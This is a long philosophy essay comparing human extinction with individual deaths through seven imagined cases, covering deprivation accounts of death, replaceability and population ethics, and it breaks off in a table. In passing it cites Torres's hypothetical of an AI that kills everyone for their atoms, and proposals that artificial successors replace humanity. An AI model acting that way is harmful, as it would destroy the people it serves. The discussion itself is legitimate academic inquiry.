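# Human Extinction and the Loss of Individual Minds: How the Two Differ Morally

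## Seven cases that separate the death of persons from the end of humanity

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species, while a person's death is the end of one individual. Neither loss requires the other. Practically everyone now living will be dead in 120 years, but humanity will still be here if people keep having children. If people stopped having children, the species would end even if every one of its last members died in bed at ninety. People easily confuse the two losses because the extinctions they usually imagine, by nuclear war, plague or asteroid, happen through the deaths of everyone alive.

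Philosophers have written about death since antiquity but, as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*, they wrote very little about human extinction until recently. One reason is that for most of Western history educated people thought it was impossible. They believed that nature was a complete chain of beings and that God would not let any link disappear. This belief lasted until around 1800, when Georges Cuvier and other naturalists established that species do go extinct. Christian doctrine also gave human beings a role in the end of history, which implied that they would not die out before then.

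The philosopher Samuel Scheffler contrasted the two losses in a Central Florida Public Media interview, *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013). Many people fear the fact that everyone around us will die someday, but nobody finds it remarkable. Scheffler said that it would be remarkable if we thought no more people were going to be born. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) starts from much the same puzzle. A disaster that killed everyone would be horrific, yet billions of people are going to die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and it is not obvious why that matters.

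### Persons, successors and kinds of extinction

A person is a self-aware individual that remembers its past and can care about its future. This definition doesn't require biology, so a machine could in principle be a person. Extinction happens to a kind rather than to an individual. Biologists count a species as extinct once its last member has died, which they can usually establish only in retrospect.

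The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, such as a week of war or a century without births. Being extinct is the lasting state afterwards, in which there are no humans. Dying and being dead differ in a similar way, and someone may dread the pain of dying without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both. Much of the ethics of extinction depends on this distinction. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, while on the further-loss view the absence of humanity is also bad.

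What comes after humanity matters too. Successors are beings that take humanity's place, and they could have quite different origins. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions descendants who have evolved into a distinct species, genetically enhanced "posthumans", artificial intelligence, and the products of mutation in some competitor species. With successors in view, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines two kinds of extinction:

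- Terminal extinction occurs if Homo sapiens dies out for good, as the dodo did.
- Final extinction occurs if Homo sapiens dies out for good and leaves no successors.

Every final extinction is therefore also terminal, but humanity could undergo a terminal extinction that isn't final. In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two, and the remaining members of Homo sapiens then die out. In another, computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines, and humans then dwindle until none are left. Even an AI that killed everyone for the atoms in their bodies would cause a terminal extinction but not a final one, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, and the AI would still exist.

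As that last example shows, calling something a "successor" guarantees little about it. Torres's AI only makes paperclips, and it might have no experiences at all. Torres uses the term "normative extinction" for cases where successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Many people think a world without consciousness would contain nothing of value, whatever its inhabitants did, so they would consider unconscious successors no better than having no successors.

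Torres has not always used the terms this way. In the discussion under *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a Daily Nous post about a survey of philosophers, Torres uses "terminal extinction" to mean that the population falls to zero, stays there and leaves no successors. The 2023 article calls this final extinction. The 2023 usage is clearer because it has a separate term for each outcome.

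A third term in the same discussion is phyletic extinction, the end of a species by evolution into another. Homo sapiens would undergo it by becoming a new posthuman species. Biologists also speak of pseudoextinction, and their classic example is the dinosaurs, which are gone but have living descendants, the birds. In this kind of extinction, every child closely resembles its parents, no one need die early, and there may be no individual whose death marks the end. The date of the extinction can even depend on where taxonomists decide to change the name. On Torres's 2023 definitions, the extinction is terminal but not final, because Homo sapiens is gone but has successors.

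### The cases

Seven imagined cases pull these possibilities apart.

1. Catastrophe. Something kills every living person, and no successors follow.
2. Childless ending. Everyone lives a full life, no one has children, and no successors follow.
3. Handover. Everyone lives a full life and no one has children, but conscious successors take humanity's place.
4. Killing and replacement. Something kills every living person, and conscious successors take humanity's place.
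5. Turnover. Something kills every living person, but new humans grow up from stored embryos and inherit the culture of the dead.
6. Conversion. Each living person gradually turns into a non-biological being that keeps that person's memories and character.
7. Merger. All living people become one mind.

Most of them have relatives in the literature, and the details of those relatives show what one has to stipulate.

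Childless ending resembles the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Scheffler doubts that people could take such news calmly. He thinks many of the things we now regard as worth doing would no longer seem so if we could not assume that others will live on. If that is right, a real last generation might not live full lives. In Childless ending, we stipulate that the last people's lives are as long and as good as they would have been had children followed. Otherwise the case would involve both the absence of later people and the misery of the last ones.

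Handover is modeled on a proposal in Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Shiller, a philosopher, argues that humans should one day give way to artificial creatures with better lives, but rules out forcing the change on existing people and rules out anyone's suicide. Humanity would end by generational replacement, or by a gradual decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely or in despair, because they would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. The proposal assumes that people can create conscious minds artificially, which Shiller regards as perhaps the most controversial part of the argument and does not try to defend fully. In Handover this assumption is stipulated to be true, but the case does not include Shiller's claim that the successors would live better than humans do.

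The violent counterpart appears in debates about utilitarianism. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes a scenario called "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings, and replace them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, and the future sum of well-being would be greater, if only slightly. Knutsson also quotes a 1984 version by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, in which everyone dies painlessly and equally happy people take their place. Jamieson calls the replacements "people", and the quoted passage allows them to be human, so his argument is as relevant to Turnover as to Killing and replacement.

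The claim that better beings should "replace" us could mean either Handover, the peaceful case, or Killing and replacement, the violent one, and the two are easy to confuse. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who writes warmly of humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, at first genetically improved and later artificial. To Knutsson's knowledge, Tännsjö has never written in favour of killing people to bring this about, and may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind.

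Turnover is the least familiar of the seven cases, though the idea behind it is not new. Finneron-Burns reads Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as picturing humanity as something that continues while individual people come and go, and infers that humanity would remain the same thing even if different people replaced everyone alive. In Turnover, that replacement happens all at once. The clause about culture is there because of a scenario of Johann Frick's, which Finneron-Burns also discusses. Frick imagines generations of humans that follow one another without knowing that earlier ones existed, each starting from scratch. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. In Turnover, the new humans know who came before them and have their libraries and languages.

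Conversion is close to what writers on the future call uploading. Nick Bostrom defines an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computations, and a successful transfer preserves memories, skills, values and consciousness. In Conversion, consciousness is also assumed to survive the change. In one common picture of uploading, a machine scans a brain and builds a copy from the results, which might leave the original person alive alongside the copy. Conversion, by contrast, is gradual, and there are never two candidates for being the original person.

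Conversion also differs from phyletic extinction, in which a species evolves into another through changes in the line of descent while each individual stays what it was at birth. In Conversion the individuals themselves change within one lifetime, so no new generation is needed.

In Merger, everyone's minds join into one at the same time. Philosophers call the joining of two or more minds fusion. The joined mind could run on linked human brains or on something else.

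### The facts of each case

The table shows what happens in each case, not how bad it is. "Early" means before the end of a full life, and present persons "continue" if they keep existing past the point when they would otherwise have died.

| Case | Who dies early? | May present persons continue? | Does Homo sapiens continue? | Does conscious life continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Everyone | No | No | Only in other animals, if they survive |
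| Childless ending | No one | No | No | Only in other animals |
| Handover | No one | No | No | Yes, in the successors |
| Killing and replacement | Everyone | No | No | Yes, in the successors |
| Turnover | Everyone | No | Yes | Yes, in the new humans |
| Conversion | No one, unless the change is itself a death | Possibly | No | Yes, in the converted beings |
| Merger | No one, unless the joining is itself a death | Possibly | Only if living human bodies carry the mind | Yes, in the one mind |

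Mogensen points out that human extinction is not the extinction of all sentient life, so a plain "no" in the last column would be wrong for the first two cases. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to us, because genetic distance makes it harder for a pathogen to cross between species. An asteroid might kill a wider range of species. "No successors" therefore means that nothing takes humanity's place, though the planet may still be full of animals.

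The third column leaves out any life after death. One reader of the Daily Nous post objected that if one of the Abrahamic religions is true, humanity may never end, though another reader denied that this follows. Torres replied that the survey tacitly assumed such religions to be false, and the table makes the same assumption.

In Torres's vocabulary, Catastrophe and Childless ending are final extinctions. Handover is terminal but not final, as is Killing and replacement. Turnover is neither, even if for some years the only humans are frozen embryos, because terminal extinction requires that the species be gone for good. Conversion is terminal because Homo sapiens disappears, but not final because the converted beings take its place. It fits the scheme awkwardly, since these successors may be the same people they succeed. Philosophers also disagree about whether "humanity" means the species,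 so the fourth column refers to Homo sapiens instead.

### Comparing the cases

The cases are useful when compared two at a time. Catastrophe and Turnover involve the same killings by the same means, but only Catastrophe ends humanity. If one is worse, the difference must come from the end of humanity or from something that goes with it, not from what happens to people alive now.

But Catastrophe also prevents all the happy lives that the new humans in Turnover would have had, and it ends a culture. Comparing Turnover with Killing and replacement helps isolate the first loss, provided that the successors are as numerous and as happy as the new humans would be. Conscious life then follows the killings in both cases, but it is human only in Turnover. To examine the loss of culture separately, one could alter Turnover along Frick's lines so that the new humans begin with no knowledge of the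 old ones.

*Handover* and *Killing and replacement* both end with Homo sapiens gone and the same successors in its place, so comparing them isolates the killing. Killing takes years of life from the victim and may also be a wrong that somebody commits. If a natural disaster does all the killing in the cases being compared, the lost years and the suffering remain, but there is no wrongdoing.

In both Childless ending and Handover, no one dies early and no human children are born. The two cases are meant to differ only in whether humanity has successors. But Shiller expects the last humans to enjoy the company of their artificial progeny. If that company makes their old age happier, Handover is better for them regardless of what happens after they die. The comparison therefore isolates the presence of successors only if the last humans' lives go equally well in both cases.

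The list leaves out the case in which everyone lives a full life and new humans follow, because nobody has to imagine it. It is the ordinary succession of generations, Scheffler's mundane fact, somewhat idealised because many people die young. Comparing it with Childless ending isolates the end of humanity, because neither case involves killing, and comparing it with Turnover isolates the killing, because humanity continues in both.

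Conversion and Merger also raise the possibility that the people alive now would not die in the transition. Conversion and Handover both leave a world of conscious beings who are not human, and no one dies by violence in either case, but the beings in Conversion may be us, while those in Handover are certainly someone else. Merger differs from Conversion mainly in that billions of people enter and a single mind comes out, with no one else left.

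## Why death is a loss to the person who dies

In three of the seven cases (Catastrophe, Killing and replacement, and Turnover), something kills everyone alive. Nearly everybody would say that those people lose something by dying, but it is hard to say what they lose or when they lose it, because once they are dead they no longer exist to be worse off.

### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, concluded that death is nothing to us, since good and bad require awareness and death takes all awareness away. His letter is short and skips steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills them in, roughly as follows:

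1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Being dead is not an experience.
3. Anything that is not an experience is bad for a person only if it causes her to have bad experiences.
4. A dead person no longer exists, so being dead causes her no experiences.
5. Therefore being dead is not bad for her.

Epicurus can still agree that a painful death is bad while the pain lasts, because his argument is about being dead rather than about dying. But if he is right, a catastrophe that killed everyone instantly and without warning would harm none of its victims.

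In *Death*, Nagel (1970) rejects the assumption that only experiences can be good or bad for a person. Suppose a man's friends betray him and he never finds out. On Epicurus's premises, nothing bad has happened to him. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way round. In an example closer to death, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. The man doesn't mind his condition, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. Yet most of us would call the injury a terrible misfortune, above all for him. We can explain why only by considering the person he was and the person he could have been now.

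A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, could reject both examples. But Epicurus's argument fails even if hedonism is true, because things can also be bad for us by preventing good experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sedating a patient, which is good for her before surgery because it prevents pain, but bad for her before a joyful occasion because she misses it. Death likewise makes her miss everything she would still have experienced.

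Philosophers disagree about when death harms the person who dies. Before she dies, her death hasn't happened yet, and afterwards she no longer exists. Some say it harms her during the years she would otherwise have enjoyed, but then they have to say how well off a person is when she doesn't exist. Broome gives a better answer in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, which is that death harms her at no particular time and that this doesn't matter. If an editor cuts the last chapter of a book, the book loses six thousand words, though none of the remaining pages loses any. We find the loss by comparing the whole book with the longer book it would have been, and we can find what she loses by comparing her whole life with the longer life she would have had.

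### The deprivation account

On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. Put as a subtraction:

badness of a death for the person who dies = value of the life she would have had if she had not died then − value of her actual life

To use this, we need a way of valuing lives. Broome surveys many, including some that give extra weight to a life that improves or to one that stays about equally good throughout. The simplest adds up how good each period is for the person.

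Suppose a woman would live to 90 if nothing killed her sooner. Each year up to 80 is worth 1 unit to her, and each of the last ten, when her health is failing, is worth half a unit, so her full life is worth 80 + 5 = 85. If she dies at 20, her life is worth 20 and she loses 65. If she dies at 80, she loses 5. Dying at 20 is therefore thirteen times as bad for her. The loss can also be negative. If her last ten years would be so painful that each was worth −1, living to 90 would be worth only 70, and dying at 80 would leave her 10 units better off.

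These results fit the common reaction that Keats's death in his twenties was tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 was not. But Nagel suspects that even a death at the end of a full life can be a loss. One objection is that the normal limit of a human life may not be a misfortune, just as blindness isn't one for a mole. Nagel replies that if everyone inevitably died after six months of agony, its being universal would not make the agony any less bad, and the same may be true of a deprivation.

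The Roman poet Lucretius raised a different difficulty by asking why people should mind missing the centuries after their death when they are not upset at having missed those before their birth. Nagel replies that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else, so nobody has lost those earlier years. He has doubts about this reply, however. He considers a fantasy from Robert Nozick in which people hatch from ancient spores and could have hatched thousands of years sooner. They would have missed a great deal of life, but Nagel thinks they would not feel about it the way people feel about death. He concludes that the comparison of lives leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness.

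### The death of a newborn

The simple subtraction implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. A newborn with the same prospects as the woman in the example loses all 85 units. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan compares the death of a teenager with that of a 28-week-old fetus, which he thinks has already begun to exist, and cannot believe that the fetus suffers the greater misfortune. The Global Burden of Disease study, which McMahan cites as influential in health policy, has used the simple subtraction and counted lives from birth. He points out that this implies that saving some number of very premature infants should take priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

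In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan defends the time-relative interest account. On this account, how bad death is for an individual depends mainly on how much good life they lose and how strong the psychological ties would have been between them at death and their later self, who would have enjoyed that life. These ties, which make up psychological continuity, include memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. A 20-year-old has plans for her thirties and, if she lives, will remember making them. A newborn has almost no such ties to its later self, so McMahan thinks the future it loses is much like somebody else's.

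Multiplying the two factors is the simplest way to illustrate the idea. The strengths below are invented.

| Age at death | Good life lost | Average strength of ties to that future | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 85 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 65 | 0.8 | 52 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The 20-year-old's death is now the worst of the three. The newborn's death would be the worst again only if the newborn's ties were stronger than about 0.61.

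In *The Worst Time to Die*, Bradley (2008) defends the opposite ranking, on which death is typically worse the earlier it comes. McMahan had objected that such a view would make it profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die immediately. A blog post, *Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013), discusses Bradley's reply that it isn't always important to prevent a great harm. This seems right for death, which is bad only because of what it takes away. Preventing the child's conception would avert the harm, but it wouldn't give the child the missing years. However, Bradley's reply doesn't address the intuition about the teenager, which is McMahan's main evidence.

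Broome raises a more technical objection, which McMahan sets out and answers. We can write each life as a list of how good its successive periods are. Ranked by total, the life (1, −1, 4) comes first with 4, (1, 1, 1) second with 3, and the short life (1) last with 1. But if someone at the end of the first period has such weak ties to the third that its 4 units count for only 0.8, living on offers her −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and dying looks better. So (1) seems better than (1, −1, 4), which makes the ranking circular.

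McMahan answers that the last comparison concerns what the individual has a stake in at that moment, which can differ from how good the lives are. This answer removes the contradiction but narrows the account. McMahan prefers to call a fetus's death a "lesser misfortune" rather than "less bad" because he is measuring the individual's stake, not how much worse the death makes the outcome. Someone could therefore accept his account and still think that a newborn's death makes the world much worse.

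### Harm to the victim, harm to others and the wrong of killing

A death can be bad for partners, children, friends and people who needed something from the dead person, as well as for the person who dies. In ordinary life, the harm to survivors is a large part of what we mind about death. If Catastrophe is sudden, that harm nearly vanishes because nobody is left to grieve, but the victims' own losses are just as large.

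How wrong it is to kill someone is a separate question from how much the victim loses. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan imagines someone who cannot live more than another day and will spend it lying in bed. A painless killing would take almost nothing from him, but it still seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the respect we owe to autonomous persons. Similarly, the woman in the earlier example loses thirteen times as much by dying at 20 as at 80, but it would be strange to call her murder at 20 thirteen times as wrong.

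According to a review of McMahan's book in the Times Literary Supplement, he thinks that the wrongness of killing varies with the harm to the victim only when the victim is not a person, and that all persons have the same claim to respect. The reviewer adds that McMahan acknowledges serious difficulties with the idea of equal respect, so this part of his view is less secure than the example of the dying man. That example alone shows that a killing can be gravely wrong even when it does the victim little harm.

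### People who never exist

Nagel says that Beethoven's having no children may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was not a misfortune for the children, because they never existed. The deprivation account compares a shorter life with a longer life of the same person, and someone who is never conceived has neither. McMahan argues that existing can be good for a person but cannot be *better* for her than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her, but there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

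Simple subtraction gives some support to the view that a child who would have had 85 units of good life loses all 85 when she dies. But it also makes the loss jump from nothing, if she is never conceived, to the largest possible amount, if she dies the moment after she begins to exist. On the time-relative account, the loss instead starts near zero and grows as her ties to her future form.

Broome dissents more moderately. He agrees that a couple harm nobody when they decide not to have a child, but denies that this settles whether the decision is bad. He argues that we have to compare the whole world with the child and without her, and that the world may be worse without her even though it is worse for no one. Derek Parfit went further with his No-Difference View, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for someone.

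McMahan tests Parfit's view by comparing two ways of adding twenty years of life, each requiring the same sacrifice. One is to save a 60-year-old stranger, who will then live to 80. The other is to ensure that a person who will live to 80 comes into existence instead of a different person who would die at 60. McMahan believes most people would see a stronger reason to save the stranger, because only the stranger would be worse off if we did nothing. A defender of Parfit's view could reject this intuition, but it is hard to give up.

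### What the victims lose in the seven cases

If the woman in the example dies at 20, she loses 65 units whether the case is Catastrophe, Turnover, or Killing and replacement, because both sides of the subtraction concern her own life. New humans may grow up from the stored embryos, or conscious machines may flourish for a million years, but neither would give her back any of the life she lost. Whether their lives could make up for hers in some overall sum is the question of replaceability, but even if they could, her own loss would be just as large.

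Nagel thinks that events after a person's death can harm her, as when someone breaks a deathbed promise. If so, a novelist killed in Turnover may fare a little better than one killed in Catastrophe, because the new humans go on reading her books, though both lose the same years of life.

In Childless ending, the end of humanity causes nobody this loss, because the last people die no sooner than they would have if children had followed. Their deaths may still be misfortunes if Nagel is right about normal lifespans. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that a last generation could suffer a different loss, because projects that need later people to continue them would stop. If people can suffer a loss without feeling it, the last people could suffer this one even in a cheerful old age. The stipulation that their lives go as well as they otherwise would must therefore cover the fate of their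 projects too. The last people then lose nothing, and on the usual view neither do the children they never had. Anyone who thinks Childless ending is bad has to explain how it can be bad without being a loss to any person.

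## Whether a new life can make up for a lost one

The victims in Turnover lose as much as the victims in Catastrophe, but new people grow up after them and live well. Perhaps the good in the new lives makes up for the good the dead lost, leaving the world as a whole no worse. Philosophers use the term "replaceability" for the idea that creating one being can fully make up for the loss of another.

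Much of the debate about replacing one life with another concerns farm animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because nobody would breed pigs if nobody ate them. The philosopher Peter Singer (2011) spells out the reasoning in *Taking Life*. The argument is that a farmer who kills a contented pig deprives it of the rest of its life, but makes up for this by raising another, equally contented pig that would not otherwise have existed. Singer doubts that the argument applies only to pigs. He imagines parents having a clone made of each newborn child, as a source of organs for the child later in life. The clones never develop beyond the mental level of an infant, and they live happily until someone painlessly kills them. If the argument works for pigs, it works for these clones too, unless belonging to the human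 species matters in itself.

### Forty years lost and eighty gained

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, no matter whose it is. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates this idea with the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

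Suppose someone kills a woman of 40 who would otherwise have lived to 80. As a result, a couple have a child they would not otherwise have had, and the child lives for 80 years. Every year is worth 1 unit to the person who lives it, and nobody else is better or worse off.

On the total view, the killing makes the outcome better by 80 − 40 = 40 units. If the child lived for only 40 years, the two outcomes would be equally good.

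The simplest person-affecting view counts only gains and losses to people who would exist either way. The woman loses 40 units. The child is not counted as gaining anything, because she would not otherwise have existed. So on this view the outcome is worse by 40 units.

Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the sum will think the killer acts wrongly whether one child or a thousand would be born as a result. This is a judgment about the act, so the same person can still think the outcome is better. The judgment doesn't apply if lightning kills the woman, but the figures on the other two views are still +40 and −40.

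The total view by itself only ranks outcomes. Traditional utilitarians add that we should always bring about the best outcome available, so their theory implies that killing the woman would be right if there were no better way to get the same result. Knutsson uses the same reasoning on a larger scale to object that they must also approve of killing everyone to make room for slightly happier beings.

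### People as containers

Critics often say that the total view treats people as containers for well-being. As Singer puts it, it doesn't matter if a container breaks, so long as we can pour the contents into another without spilling any. He adds that the image is misleading, because pleasure cannot exist apart from a being who feels it. But the critics' complaint is that if we value only the sum of well-being for its own sake, then the woman mattered only as a place where some of it happened.

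Chappell's *Value Receptacles* defends utilitarians by distinguishing two versions of their theory. In the crude version, only total well-being has ultimate value. In his own version, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's well-being is a separate thing of value. His *Separate people have independent value* illustrates the difference with banknotes. Nobody is torn between a $20 bill and two tens, because we care only about how much money we have. A utilitarian who valued only the total would be just as indifferent when choosing which of two people to save, and Chappell thinks it would be obscene to regard human lives this way. Someone who valued each person separately would be torn, and would regret the death of whichever one she could not save.

 

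Chappell's utilitarian would mourn the woman of 40 but still rank the outcome in which she dies as better by 40 units. Chappell therefore answers the charge that utilitarians must be indifferent between people, but in his version of utilitarianism the child's life still outweighs the woman's loss.

### Singer's line between persons and other beings

Singer accepted replaceability for some beings and tried to avoid it for persons. When he wrote *Taking Life*, he was mainly a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. He imagines an animal that is conscious but has no sense of itself as existing over time. It expects nothing when it falls asleep, and when it wakes it does not know that it existed before. If someone kills it in its sleep and a similar animal comes into existence, the animals are aware of no more than if one animal had slept and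 woken. Singer thinks that for such beings, birth and death cancel out. But a person may want to finish her studies, have children or go on living. Her death thwarts those desires, and somebody else's birth does not satisfy them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this difference should not matter to a preference utilitarian. If other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, why can't new preferences, created to take its place, outweigh it too?

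Singer replied with what he calls the debit view of preferences. Creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Killing the woman of 40 therefore leaves a debit that nobody will cancel, while satisfying all of the child's desires would only cancel the debits created with them. The debit view also explains why it seems wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to have one who will be happy.

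However, nobody satisfies all her desires, so even the best human life leaves a small debit, and it would apparently have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. He compares a universe without any sentient life to one with several billion people who enjoy love, knowledge and beauty but die with some desires unsatisfied. The second universe seems obviously better to him, though he admits he has no argument to persuade someone who disagrees. He also admits it is hard to know what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

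Singer made further concessions when he answered his readers in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011). He said that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between replaceable and irreplaceable beings. He also said that his argument shows only that an equally good new life fails to make up for a killing, and does not rule out killing one being to replace it with a much better-off one. The child with 80 years ahead of her might well be that much better off than the woman, in which case the debit view would not protect the woman.

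### McMahan against the debit view

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees with Singer that some beings are replaceable and persons are not, but thinks that the debit view cannot explain why. He borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. Some desires, usually including the desire for water, matter only if we will be alive to have them. Others, which Williams called categorical, give us a reason to stay alive, as wanting to finish a novel might. The debit view fits thirst fairly well. But if it were true of every desire, each one we acquired would put us below zero, since we begin life without any, and satisfying it would at best bring us back to zero. As far as preferences go, nobody could ever be well off, and no life could be worth living.

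McMahan concludes that gaining and satisfying a categorical desire must be a positive good. If it is good in the life of someone who already exists, it should also be good in the life of someone we create, in which case Hart's objection succeeds.

Singer could say that new desires are good for us when they serve a desire we already have, such as the desire to go on having a good life. McMahan asks what a good life could be on the debit view, other than one that satisfies our existing desires. If it is something more, then something other than satisfying preferences makes it good. He also cites Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness, which is hard to reconcile with treating every unsatisfied desire as a privation.

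Adding the second kind of value doesn't solve Singer's problem either. If the happiness in a child's life can outweigh the desires she will never satisfy, having children is permissible, but then enough happiness in new lives can also outweigh a person's frustrated desire to live, which makes persons replaceable. Singer could avoid that conclusion by holding that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire, but then having children is wrong. Limiting this absolute priority to the desire to go on living would hardly help, since most children will eventually die with that desire unsatisfied.

 

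Singer has largely conceded the point. In the *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), he writes that McMahan ably shows the difficulties the combined view gets him into, and explains that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his book was due. He is now a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain instead of preferences. McMahan thinks this change makes no difference to replaceability, because replaceability depends on whether a theory counts the well-being of people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Utilitarians can choose to count it or not, whether they measure well-being by pleasure or by preferences.

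### The Non-Identity Problem

Singer also argued for replaceability from the fact that our acts often decide who will exist. Derek Parfit imagined two women. The first is pregnant, and her child will have a disability unless she takes a harmless pill. The second is not yet pregnant, and any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same disability, but a child conceived later will not. Neither woman takes the precaution, and both children have lives worth living.

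The first child can complain that her mother should have taken the pill, but the second cannot complain that her mother should have waited, because a later conception would have produced a different child. Yet many people think that the two women acted equally wrongly. This is the Non-Identity Problem, and it is serious for person-affecting views because the second woman seems to have made things worse without making them worse for anyone. In Singer's larger example, if we keep burning fossil fuels, people in the twenty-third century will have worse lives than people would have had under a greener policy. But that policy would also have changed who met and had children together, so the people living in the hotter world would never have existed under that policy.

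Singer infers that we must give weight to the lives of people who might exist, and he takes this as a step towards replaceability. McMahan replies that this falls far short of establishing replaceability. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, so the same number of people will exist either way, which Parfit called a Same Number Choice. Replacing someone is a Different Number Choice, because the alternative to creating the new person is to create nobody.

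Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 adds 60 years of good life, and so does creating a person who will live to 60. McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each, and notes that Parfit never claimed we do. One can therefore agree with Parfit about the two women and still deny that a new life makes up for a lost one.

McMahan also finds a conflict between Singer's two arguments. If Parfit is right, the reason to benefit an existing person is no stronger than the reason to create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one. But Singer's defence of persons depends on giving extra weight to the preferences of those who already exist.

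### McMahan's own view of persons

Unlike a strict person-affecting theorist, McMahan thinks we have a reason to create people who will live well, though it is weaker than our reason to give the same amount of good to someone who already has an interest in it. On his time-relative account, a fetus late in pregnancy, or a newborn, has only a weak interest in its future. If it has an incurable condition that would make its life short and poor, and the parents could not have both children, McMahan thinks the reason to have a healthier child instead can outweigh that interest, and in that sense he accepts that some human beings are replaceable.

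Persons have much stronger interests in going on living, but this alone does not make them irreplaceable. Suppose, for illustration, that a year for someone who already exists counts ten times as much as a year for someone we create. Killing the woman of 40 would then lose 400 units of value, and creating the child would add only 80, but creating six such children would add 480. A larger multiplier would only raise the number of children needed to outweigh the loss.

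McMahan therefore rejects utilitarianism and accepts a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, so replacing a person might be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, but he thinks it never is in practice. The constraint doesn't apply when nobody does the killing, as when lightning strikes the woman. McMahan can then appeal only to the extra weight he gives to her interests, and enough new lives could outweigh that.

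### Frick's comparison with promises

Johann Frick denies that new lives can be weighed against lost ones at all. He thinks that well-being matters because people matter, and that utilitarians get this backwards by treating people as mattering because they have well-being. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares them to our reasons to keep promises. Once you have made a promise, it is good to keep it, but that is no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if a child exists, we have reason to make her happy, but the prospect of her happiness is no reason to create her.

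On this account, the child's 80 years cannot make up for the woman's 40. The woman already existed, so we had reasons to care how her life went. Before the child existed, her future happiness was not a reason to create her, so it cannot offset the woman's loss.

Frick can also explain what the second of Parfit's women did wrong. He holds that someone who will create one of two people should choose the one for whom she can better meet the standard that will then apply, much as someone who must make one of two promises should make the one she can keep. Bykvist and Campbell criticise this account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), but consider it more plausible than earlier attempts to explain why we have reason not to create unhappy people and no reason to create happy ones.

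In *Against conditional beneficence*, Chappell objects that promises are a poor model for people. Breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is neutral, so a promise can't improve things. If people are like that, a happy life is no better than no life, which Chappell finds disrespectful to humanity. He also thinks Frick is not justified in accepting the asymmetry. Frick allows that a person's misery can give us a reason not to create her, although she doesn't exist yet, and Chappell asks why her happiness can't also give us a reason to create her.

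The comparison with promises does not answer Chappell's good question. But even if Chappell is right that we have some reason to create happy people, that reason may be much weaker than our reason to keep existing people alive, as McMahan believes. Replaceability requires the two reasons to be equally strong.

Chappell's objection to Frick's account of the two women is narrower. Suppose one possible person has a congenital condition that limits how well her life can go, but her life would go as well as it could. Another would be far happier but would fall a little short of the best life he could have. If each life is judged against the best that person could have, Frick's principle seems to favour creating the first person. Frick could avoid this by using one scale for everybody, but Chappell doubts that a single scale fits the rest of the theory.

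### Broome's greediness objection

The idea that new lives are neutral faces a more formal problem. Broome (2005) finds the idea attractive but argues in *Should We Value Population?* that it cannot be true as a claim about how good outcomes are. The table gives the lifetime well-being of four possible people in each of three populations.

| Population | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Total |
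|---|---|---|---|---|---|
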